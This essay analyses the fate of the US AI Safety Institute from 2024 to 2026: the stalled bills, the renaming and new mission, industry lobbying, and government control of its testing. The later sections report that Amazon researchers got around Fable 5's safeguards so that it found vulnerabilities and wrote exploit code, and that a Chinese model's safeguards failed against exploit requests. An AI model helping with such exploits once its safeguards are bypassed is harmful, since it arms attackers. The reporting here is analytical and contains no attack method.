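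The obvious way to pass the legislation was to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill. After the November election, legislators in both parties still hoped to make the institute permanent. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that Republicans were the most optimistic, even though Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order. Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and Johnson had been working on a package of AI measures to add to the defense bill or another must-pass bill.

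The package never appeared. When negotiators released the defense bill on 7 December, Axios (2024) found few AI provisions in it, most of them for the military's own use. The following week, Schumer said he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. Axios blamed a few Republican holdouts in the Senate, including Cruz, for keeping several AI measures, including the institute bill, out of must-pass legislation.

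Congress gave the defense bill its final approval on 18 December. Mintz (2024) expected the bill's AI provisions to be the only AI provisions that Congress would pass. FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* records that Cantwell formally sent her bill from the committee to the full Senate, also on 18 December, 140 days after the committee had approved it. In Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2024), Senator John Cornyn called 20 December the last day of that Congress. It formally ended on 3 January 2025, and both bills expired.

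### Why broad support did not produce a law

Lack of time is the best-documented explanation for the bills' failure. The Senate committee lost more than two months between May and July, and two law firms warned that summer that little time remained. Their warnings came before the election, so its result cannot be the whole reason the bills failed.

The shortage of time also gave a single opponent more power. The Senate can pass an uncontroversial bill in minutes if no member objects. If one does, the majority leader may need several days of debate and 60 votes, and few leaders will give that much time to a small office in the Commerce Department. Cruz and a few colleagues could therefore stop the bill without winning support for his moratorium. They only had to make the bill too slow to pass alone and too awkward to include in a larger one. Axios's reporting supports the second point, and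 the first is an inference from how the Senate works.

Congress also had no deadline for acting on the institute bills. The institute would keep operating as usual if they failed, whereas the armed forces would have gone without authorizations their planners counted on if the defense bill had failed. This is also an inference, but it would explain why supporters depended so heavily on someone else's bill. The manufacturing centers' defenders had an easier task in 2025, because contracts had just expired and senators could complain about that immediately.

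It is harder to say how much the election mattered. Schumer gave his account as a party leader explaining why his own plan had failed, though Axios also described a general move away from regulation. The incentives had certainly changed, because Republicans would control the White House and both chambers in January, and Cruz would chair the committee that had handled the bill. Republicans who liked the institute could wait and write a version that suited the new president, and those who disliked it could wait for Trump to revoke the order behind the institute. Young was already planning to reintroduce the bill and said he was "happy to call it something else". According to MeriTalk, he and his original cosponsors reintroduced it in February 2026, using the center's new name.

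The last explanation is that many people supported the bills but few made them a priority. This is mostly inference, because nobody recorded what the companies told senators in private. But the Senate bill was one of ten AI bills from a single committee meeting, the House bill was one of nine from another, and many of the same companies and legislators supported several of them. A senator who was serious about the institute could have threatened to delay something Cruz wanted, but there is no public report that anyone did.

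Cruz's success with his narrower amendments may have further hurt the bills' chances of passing. Leaders would have had to reconcile the two bills, and House Democrats would probably have wanted the language on equity removed. Removing it would have given Cruz another reason to object.

### Would the bills have prevented the later changes?

If Congress had passed one of these bills in December 2024, the law would still have allowed most of what the executive branch has done to the institute since then. The executive branch has changed the institute's name and mission, removed a director, stopped publishing some results and asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office.

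| Later change | Senate bill as introduced | Senate bill as approved by committee | House bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New name** | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, but without "safety" from the start |
| **New priorities** | Mostly allowed | Mostly allowed | Mostly allowed |
| **Removing a director** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Withholding results** | Allowed | Allowed, and in some cases required | Probably allowed, but staff could report suppression |
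| **Informal reporting to the White House** | Probably allowed | Allowed, except for companies' confidential material | Allowed |

The name would have had the clearest protection. Each text specified what the body "shall be known as" or was "to be known as", so Lutnick could not have changed it officially without Congress, though he could still have used another name in press releases. However, the House bill would have renamed the US AI Safety Institute, with the support of many of the organizations that had asked for a statute.

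The bills would have stopped a secretary from abandoning AI measurement altogether, but not from changing what the staff spent most of their time on. The House bill listed activities that the center "may include", among them evaluations of what models can do. It also required officials to assess how AI could create risks to economic or national security, but they could have met that requirement by studying Chinese models instead of American ones. The Senate bill was firmer about the testing program and would have required its staff to prioritize cyber, biological and other serious threats until about the end of 2031. Neither bill required the government to test models before release, although the October letter had asked Congress to protect such testing.

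No version of the bills would have protected the director from dismissal. The original Senate bill created the post but gave the director no fixed term and no protection against removal. The House bill made the head of NIST the director unless that official chose someone else, so the center would have had a director whenever NIST had a head. But a president who wanted to remove a designee would only have had to persuade the head of NIST, whom the president can also dismiss.

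The version the Senate committee approved might have been worse for publishing the institute's findings than having no statute. It allowed officials to release "aggregated, deidentified information" but did not require them to release anything. The Future of Life Institute feared that someone could read "deidentified" as a ban on naming the models tested. A secretary who wanted to withhold an embarrassing report could have cited the law, at least where the findings relied on material the company had marked confidential.

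Only the House bill had a provision against suppressing research. It would have required the center to follow federal scientific integrity policies under a 2007 law, which are meant to keep officials from suppressing or distorting research by government scientists. It would also have let employees, companies and members of the public report violations confidentially. The policies already applied to NIST, so the reporting channel was the main addition. An employee whose research was withheld could have complained confidentially but could not have forced its publication. The center would also have had to send Congress its budget, goals and priorities every year, so committees would have learned of a change of mission from an official document.

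Only the original Senate bill specified whom a director reported to. That provision would have applied only to the formal chain of command, so a director who reported to NIST could still have briefed a presidential aide. The strongest barrier to the White House was the confidentiality clause in the committee's version, although companies probably wanted it for commercial reasons. It would have let only the company and the institute see material that a developer had marked confidential, which would have excluded White House offices. The clause would not have covered the institute's own conclusions, and a developer that noticed a violation would have had to decide whether to complain about the president's staff.

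All three texts would have prevented the institute's outright closure, which did not happen even without them. The House bill limited even this protection, since the duty to establish the center was "subject to the availability of appropriations" and would have expired after six years. Under either bill, a secretary could have kept the office open but replaced its director, changed its priorities and shelved its reports.

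## The change of mission in 2025

The 2024 bills expired 17 days before Trump took office, but the institute still had supporters in both parties. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) that NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to give the whole government technical help with AI. The article also cited Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who thought many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause or another attempt at censorship. But he also thought a Republican administration could do focused work on major AI risks in a way a Democratic one could not. This was a good forecast, because by June 2025 the administration had taken the word "safety" out of the institute's name but kept its tests for dangerous abilities.

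### The threat to the staff

Trump's repeal of Biden's order on 20 January did not abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. But its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). NIST's director had already left, so neither body had a permanent head.

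Some of the institute's supporters tried to build good relations with the new Commerce Secretary. The day before Kelly left, Axios (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI Policy, the Future of Life Institute and two other groups had urged the Senate to confirm Howard Lutnick, partly because he backed NIST's work on standards. Lutnick had told senators that NIST was "an essential hub of knowledge" and that he wanted a light-touch, standards-based approach to AI.

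The White House was less supportive. It sent no one from the institute to that month's international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15 percent of its staff. Most were probationary employees, who are easier for the government to dismiss because they are new to their jobs. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. ARI expected the institute to lose more than half of them, and Meyer wrote that it was "effectively done for."

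Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was more cautious, reporting that officials had not yet decided how many people to dismiss. It was also unclear whether anyone had singled out the institute, because the same plan would have removed more than half of the staff who distributed semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

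Advocacy groups objected at once. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), the Center for AI Policy's director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the plans an "alarming threat" to the country's ability to develop AI responsibly. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the cuts "a gift to China." The head of the Center for Democracy & Technology also defended the institute by name, although her group had signed neither of the 2024 letters asking for a statute.

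The institute's supporters in Congress were quieter. The offices of Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Chuck Schumer declined to comment when Axios (2025) asked. So did the office of Jay Obernolte, who had said earlier that month that he would reintroduce his bill to rename the institute. Three House Democrats, including Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Lutnick on 25 February, but the passage that Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) quotes is about semiconductors and competition with China.

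On 3 March the department dismissed 73 people. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff, so the people who tested AI models apparently kept their jobs.

The dates make it doubtful that the institute's supporters reduced the number of dismissals from 497 to 73. Two letters to Lutnick came after the dismissals, one from the Telecommunications Industry Association and several cybersecurity groups on 6 March and the other from eight technology and advocacy groups on 10 March. The known objections before 3 March came mainly from nonprofits and Democrats, whom the administration had little reason to please. Companies may have complained privately, but another plausible explanation is that a federal judge had just told the government's personnel office to withdraw its instruction to dismiss probationary employees. Axios' *Science and tech agency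 cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) reports that the National Science Foundation took back about half of the 170 people it had dismissed.

### A defense that offered a new mission

The letter of 10 March is the best evidence of what the supporters were prepared to defend. Its signers, listed in i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), included ARI, the Center for AI Policy, the Center for Data Innovation and the Software & Information Industry Association, all of which had signed at least one of the 2024 letters. They did not mention the institute, but warned that shrinking NIST or eliminating its AI work would hurt American companies, and reminded Lutnick that this work had begun in Trump's first term.

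The signers also accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach" and offered to help design a "reshaped approach" that served security and the economy. This was sensible lobbying, since an official who had just dismissed 73 people was unlikely to respond to praise for Biden's policies. But by signing the letter, two groups worried about catastrophic risk told the secretary that he could change the mission if he kept the capacity.

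ARI did defend the institute by name elsewhere, publicizing a letter on 6 March from the AI Innovators Alliance, a group of start-up founders, in support of NIST, the institute and a national research computing program. ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, described the institute as "squarely on the pro-innovation side," according to MacKenzie. Most other defenders of NIST were concerned with different parts of the agency. The cybersecurity industry wanted to protect the cybersecurity staff, and the Oregon congressional delegation (2025) wrote about the state's manufacturers. In a letter to NIST's acting director on 11 March, House Science Committee Democrats (2025) argued that Congress had appropriated money for staff and that the firings violated the Impoundment Control Act.

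In early March, NIST began to change the institute's purpose by sending members of the institute's consortium a revised research agreement. According to Biometric Update, NIST told scientists who worked with the institute to remove "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. By April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the administration's directive to rid AI of what it called "ideological bias" was reaching NIST's scientists and their outside partners.

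New wording does not necessarily stop research. A scientist who looks for ways to make a model help with a cyberattack can call the work "security" and continue. Research on whether a model treats women and men equally is harder to rename, so the change probably harmed work on fairness more than it harmed tests for dangerous abilities.

### The new mission, duty by duty

Lutnick announced the new name and mission on 3 June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd description of the institute, which had no power to censor or regulate anyone. The statement then listed duties much closer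 to the old mission than his remarks suggest.

| Task | Before | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreements with developers** | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| **Tests for dangerous abilities** | Frontier models, with a focus on national security | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| **Testing before release** | Possible under the 2024 agreements | Not mentioned |
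| **Guidelines** | Safety, security and testing of models; authenticating AI-generated content | Measuring and improving security; helping industry write voluntary standards |
| **Research** | Fundamental research on AI safety | Collaborative research with industry |
| **Foreign AI systems** | Not a founding task | Assess their abilities, their adoption and any hidden flaws |
| **Other governments** | Cooperate with Britain's institute and others | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; ensure American dominance of AI standards |
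| **Contact with companies** | Main contact for voluntary testing, from October 2024 | "Primary point of contact" for testing and collaborative research |

The institute kept the most specialized part of its work, its voluntary agreements and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the change as a greater focus on the potential of commercial AI, with continued work on safety and vulnerabilities.

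The word "demonstrable" could narrow the tests. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps someone find a software flaw, but they do not yet have a comparable way to demonstrate that a future model would escape human control. An official could cite the word as grounds for stopping research on that danger, although the phrase "such as" before the examples means the list is not exhaustive.

The losses are mostly omissions. In 2024 Kelly described the institute's mandate as developing guidelines, evaluating models and pursuing fundamental research, according to The Washington Times (2024). Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, spoke of creating "the science, practice, and policy of AI safety and trustworthiness" in NIST (2024). Lutnick's list has no separate duty to do fundamental research and does not mention trustworthiness, which in NIST's use covers qualities such as fairness and privacy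 as well as security. The list does not forbid such work, but an employee who wants to spend money on it can no longer cite a listed duty to justify it.

The duty to oppose foreign regulation is the strangest of the additions for a measurement agency. If the center finds that an American model can help someone make a pathogen, a European regulator could use that finding to justify restricting the model. The center is also supposed to guard American companies against foreign restrictions it considers unnecessary, so it now has a reason to hesitate before publishing, though the staff might publish anyway. The duty to assess foreign systems creates a temptation to publish bad findings about Chinese models, since they help American companies.

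In November 2026, NIST's page for the center used the center's third name but still listed these duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI."

### What the companies asked for in March

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a new AI Action Plan should include. It received more than 10,000 comments, many of them from supporters of the institute. These submissions are useful because companies wrote them three months before Lutnick announced the new mission.

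Anthropic (2025) made the most direct request, asking the administration on 6 March to "preserve the AI Safety Institute" and build on its agreements with companies. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly, "foreign or domestic," for uses and misuses that affect national security, and it gave two examples. The American and British institutes had helped to confirm that Anthropic's latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become more capable of supporting parts of biological weapons development. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was less dangerous in itself, but it answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons even when the intent was obviously malicious.

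Anthropic also repeated its 2023 argument that measurement has to come before regulation. The rule it had in mind would require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them.

OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies voluntarily give the government access to models and information in exchange for protection from state AI laws, of which legislators had proposed 781 that year. The Commerce Department would oversee the arrangement, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute," and give American companies "a single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government. The office would evaluate foreign models for "back doors or malign influence" and coordinate standards for managing security risks. OpenAI put this proposal first in its submission, under the heading "Preemption," the legal term for a federal law overriding state laws. It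 conceded in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) does not name the institute. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, but it still wanted Commerce and NIST to create voluntary technical evaluations for major risks and to research safety benchmarks. It had a commercial reason to want American testing. Google proposed that a developer's home government should test its most capable models and that other countries should accept the results, so that a company could "test once, run everywhere." Without a credible American tester, a foreign government would have less reason to waive its own tests. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and it wanted the government to combat restrictive AI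 rules abroad.

TechNet, a trade association for technology executives that signed the March letter to Lutnick, proposed much the same exchange as OpenAI, sharing knowledge and access in return for federal rules that would override restrictive state ones (TechNet, 2025). It also asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. It suggested that the government prefer contractors that had signed agreements on testing for national security risks, and that it "push back against harmful and overreaching regulations" abroad, particularly in the European Union. According to TechTarget, the Center for Data Innovation wanted the administration to preserve the institute but refocus it on basic standards for governing AI.

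In 2026, after the change of mission, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, gave the company's reasons for working with the center. She said in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that testing for national security and large-scale public safety risks depends on expertise that only government bodies like the center and the agencies they work with have. That explains why a company with large testing teams of its own would want the center to exist, but not what Microsoft wanted from it in early 2025.

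| Request in March 2025 | Who asked | In Lutnick's statement? |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the institute, perhaps in a new form** | Anthropic, OpenAI, Center for Data Innovation | Yes |
| **Evaluate national security risks** | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Yes |
| **Evaluate foreign models** | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes |
| **Give companies a single contact** | OpenAI | Yes, for testing and research |
| **Resist foreign AI rules** | Google, TechNet | Yes |
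| **Provide classified computing for tests** | Anthropic | No; the center leads unclassified evaluations |
| **Override state laws** | OpenAI, Google, TechNet | No |

### Whether the "front door" came first

OpenAI's submission used the phrase "front door" on 13 March, almost 12 weeks before Lutnick's statement used "primary point of contact." Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, came even closer to Lutnick's phrase the same day, when he suggested that the institute could be the main point of contact between the federal government and the private sector (Insurance Journal, 2025). The passages on foreign models are also similar. OpenAI wanted evaluations for "back doors or malign influence," and Lutnick's list includes "malign foreign influence" and "the possibility of backdoors."

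But others had the idea before OpenAI. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had made the institute the main contact for voluntary testing, and the Software & Information Industry Association had asked Congress for something similar that month. The worry about back doors was also common after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Commerce officials may have borrowed OpenAI's language, or both may have picked up phrases circulating in Washington. The order of the documents doesn't show which happened, and nobody has published a draft that would.

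OpenAI got only part of the bargain it sought. Lutnick gave the companies a point of contact in government but no protection from state laws, which he had no power to override.

### How supporters took the news

ARI welcomed the new center. Carson said the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" reflected support from legislators, industry groups and the public, according to MacKenzie. He praised the center's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and risks from domestic and foreign models, and said lawmakers still had to give it enough resources and authority.

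Carson was right that the core mission continued, if that mission was testing models for dangerous abilities. His explanation for why it continued is harder to check. ARI had spent more than a year organizing that support, so it had an interest in saying the support had worked, and Lutnick's statement does not mention that support. Carson also needed to keep working with the department, and ARI would have found it harder to ask for money and a statute under the new name in July if it had denounced that name in June.

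No organization that signed the 2024 letters appears to have publicly called the change a loss. The clearest criticism came from outside the coalition. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece published on 3 July that the new name marked a move from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all." This is a fair reading of Lutnick's remarks, but Carvao gives little weight to the tests that stayed on the list.

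The signers may have stayed silent because they were satisfied, or because they were relieved, since many of them had expected in February that the institute would lose most of its staff. Companies with federal contracts also had reason to keep quiet.

### The Action Plan's longer list

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and it gave the center more to do than Lutnick had. House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, sets out the main recommendations:

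- **Dangerous abilities:** lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and new security vulnerabilities.
- **Research:** with the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, give priority to interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), control (keeping them under human control) and robustness against attack.
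- **Evaluation:** help to build a national system for testing the performance and reliability of AI.
- **Foreign projects:** help intelligence agencies and others collect information on advanced AI projects abroad.
- **Protection:** strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, prepare the government to respond to AI incidents, and develop standards for secure data centers.
- **Staff:** recruit leading AI researchers, as several other agencies were also to do.

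The item on control is the most surprising. In July, seven weeks after Lutnick had told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks, the White House asked it to help with research on a danger that the 2024 letters had avoided mentioning. Safety groups thus got something they had not dared to request alongside their industry partners. The White House also used the plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework, so groups concerned about discrimination suffered another setback.

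The plan could not provide money, and most of its recommendations assigned the work to several agencies at once, so each could easily leave it to the others. In late 2026, the center's page does not list interpretability or control among its duties.

The House Science Committee noted that the plan's recommendations on evaluation matched both Lutnick's announcement and Obernolte's 2024 bill. Anthropic welcomed the plan's emphasis on safety testing and wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission, but it still wanted stricter export controls and rules requiring developers to be more open about their work.

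### Defeat, or what business wanted?

These events can be read as a failure by the supporters. Eight months after the October letter, Congress had still not passed a statute, and the commerce secretary had changed the institute's name and mission with a press release, much as the Center for AI Policy had warned. The congressional sponsors had declined to comment when the staff's jobs were at risk, and nobody who signed the letters publicly defended the old mission.

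By 10 March several members of the coalition were offering Lutnick a reshaped NIST. This also weakens the reading that the coalition lost a fight, because it suggests that those members did not fight the change. It is unclear from the record whether they had given up something they valued or something they had never cared much about. It is also unclear what would have happened without them. Lutnick might have closed the institute if no company had wanted it, in which case keeping the tests was a success. Or he might have kept it anyway, because he admired NIST and wanted to know what Chinese models could do.

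The other reading is that the change gave most of the business supporters what they had wanted. The June statement included almost every request they had made in March about the office itself. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also endorsed a 2024 House bill that dropped "safety" from the office's name, so the word was evidently not essential to them.

The March submissions are weaker evidence of industry influence than they look, because companies wrote them for an administration whose opinions they already knew. OpenAI put a quotation from Trump's executive order above its proposals, and Google quoted Vance in its second paragraph. A company that asks for what it expects to get will usually seem to have succeeded. The same groups' statements from before the election are more informative. In October 2024, when it could not know who would win, the Software & Information Industry Association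 already wanted a single contact for developers and relief from state laws. But the joint letter it signed that month also asked for testing before release, which Lutnick's statement omits. The statement also omits protection from state laws, which OpenAI and TechNet wanted most in exchange for their cooperation.

The second reading fits the trade associations best. They had valued the institute for its voluntary standards and for making further regulation less likely, and the new center's stated purposes included both. This is not evidence that they brought the change about, and the reading fits the rest of the coalition less well. The safety groups kept the tests they cared about most but lost an office whose stated purpose was safety. For groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had defended the institute in February, the change was closer to a plain loss, because the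 new mission did not include work on fairness.

Anthropic's position was in between. It had asked the administration to preserve the institute and its testing agreements, and the administration did. But Anthropic wanted the tests partly to give the government evidence for one day deciding whether to make testing compulsory. The office now responsible for gathering that evidence also had orders to argue against regulation abroad.

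## The loss of directors, public reports and distance from the White House in 2026

At the start of 2026, the institute had a different mission from the one its supporters had described to Congress, but it still had technical staff, agreements with developers and the freedom to publish its results. During the year it lost two directors and some of that freedom, and the White House began dealing directly with the institute's officials. None of these changes required a vote in Congress. The institute's supporters mostly reacted individually or not at all.

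### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct the institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that he was removed four days into the job and links his removal to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had asked Burns to resign after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic.

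The department's account is milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still in the hiring process when the department chose someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

The two accounts differ mainly on whether Burns had started work. The department gave no reason for changing its mind, so its account does not rule out the Post's explanation. The timing also supports the Post's account. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security."

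If the Post is right, a connection to Anthropic, one of the institute's most committed supporters, had become a reason to keep someone from running it. Anthropic could hardly speak up for Burns, because its support would have confirmed the objection to him. Nobody else appears to have campaigned for him. Burns also had no time to build a record as director, which Astin's defenders could cite in 1953.

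His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He was already an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

### New agreements and a missing web page

Fall's first weeks went well for the institute. In early May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements. The institute had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. It now had agreements with five leading developers, up from two. One of the new ones, xAI, had signed none of the 2024 letters.

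The agreements cover evaluations both before and after a model's public release. Lutnick's 2025 list of duties had omitted testing before release. The department restored it through these written agreements, without a statute.

Later in May the department removed the official description of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explaining why. There is no sign that it canceled the agreements. That summer, two people familiar with the institute's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as before.

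NIST also renamed the consortium of outside organizations that contributes to the institute's guidelines. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), the AI Safety Institute Consortium became the NIST AI Consortium, and its tasks now include promoting American AI technology. The consortium had kept "safety" in its name for nearly a year after the institute dropped it.

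### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to Budd (2026), the order told the Treasury Secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The institute leads only unclassified evaluations, so it did not control this rival process.

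A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The institute could still test models and share the results within the government.

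The Journal's unnamed sources said the pause would last while the government implemented the new order. They also described growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. In public, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort," which does not explain the pause in publishing.

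The security concern is serious, because a report that explains how testers got around a model's safeguards could teach an attacker to do the same. But the institute could publish the results without the methods, and the danger would remain after officials had implemented the order. A temporary halt makes more sense if officials wanted time to decide which agency would speak for the government about AI models. Some of them told the Journal that the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing, which suggests that this was undecided.

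OpenAI called for a stronger institute a week before the halt became public, asking policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Because of the timing, this request cannot be read as a protest against the halt, and no frontier developer appears to have protested publicly. OpenAI had not signed the joint letter that asked Congress for more money in April, so it may have preferred to ask alone.

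The earliest known objection from Congress came from Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican who had added a provision on China to the Senate's 2024 bill. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let the institute keep working alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published." He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

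The letter was polite, praised the NSA and did not ask who had ordered the halt. It went to one of the officials who had reportedly ordered it, with copies to Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

### What stopped and what continued

The Associated Press's November report that the institute had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST published at least two assessments of Chinese models in the six weeks after the reported halt, and it published guidance in the autumn.

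| Published | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | The Chinese model's abilities and how heavily it censors its answers |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Another Chinese model |
| *9 June 2026* | *The Journal reports the halt* | |
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese model's abilities, safeguards and security |
| July 2026 | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, with Britain's institute | A Chinese model's cyber abilities |
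| Autumn 2026 | Practices for incident readiness | How to prepare for and respond to incidents while training and testing models |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft guidance on uplift | How to measure what people can do with a model's help that they could not do without it |

The GLM-5.2 assessment is the clearest evidence that the halt was only partial. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. The institute dated its 21-page report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), 8 July, and NIST published it on 17 July. In the summary, CAISI (2026) judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits. CAISI also found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

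The pause either ended within weeks or never covered every model, and nobody has announced which. Officials may have seen little harm in reporting on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, because the developers were letting anyone download both models and unflattering findings about Chinese models suited the administration.

The institute seems to have stopped publishing findings on censorship. NIST had reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, at rates close to those of the most censored Chinese model the institute had tested. The key findings on GLM-5.2 do not mention censorship. This is odd, because the White House had told the institute in its Action Plan to study whether Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate."

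The public's loss of information about American models is harder to establish. All the model assessments on NIST's list of recent AI news, from before and after June, are of Chinese models, so we cannot point to a regular series of reports on American models that ended. But according to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute found, and none from the American institute. The American testers may have found nothing new, or they may have found things that neither they nor the companies disclosed.

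### Testing Mythos and Fable while others decided

On the day the halt became public, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon had signed all three of the 2024 letters, and the Commerce Department had made the institute industry's "primary point of contact"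 for testing, but Amazon took this urgent test result to the Treasury first.

The next day Lutnick, at Trump's direction, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to expect export controls. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei called back to say the controls would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

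Anthropic thought this was a mistake. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, and it later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Administration officials told Axios that the company had released the model knowing that someone could get around the safeguards.

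The institute seems to have tested the model a few days before the ban, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on what happened. It cites Politico's list of seven officials who joined the White House's first discussions, including Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick, and none of the seven worked at the institute.

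Fall had more to do once the models were offline. He held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Anthropic sent engineers to show that it had already fixed the problem. The institute and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, a U.S. official told Axios, and the company had to make more. Various agency heads then gave their approval. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

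Transformer calls the institute's role peripheral, which seems fair for the decision to impose the ban but understates its role in the repair, where Anthropic apparently had to do extra work because of the institute's judgment. Even then, the judgment mattered only because officials who could lift the ban were prepared to wait for it.

Outsiders cannot check what that judgment was. Anthropic wrote that the institute's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." The official who spoke to Axios said the testers had sent the company back for further fixes. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but the first repair did not reliably block Amazon's method. A one-page summary from the institute would have cleared this up, but the only accounts available come from the company it tested and an anonymous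 official.

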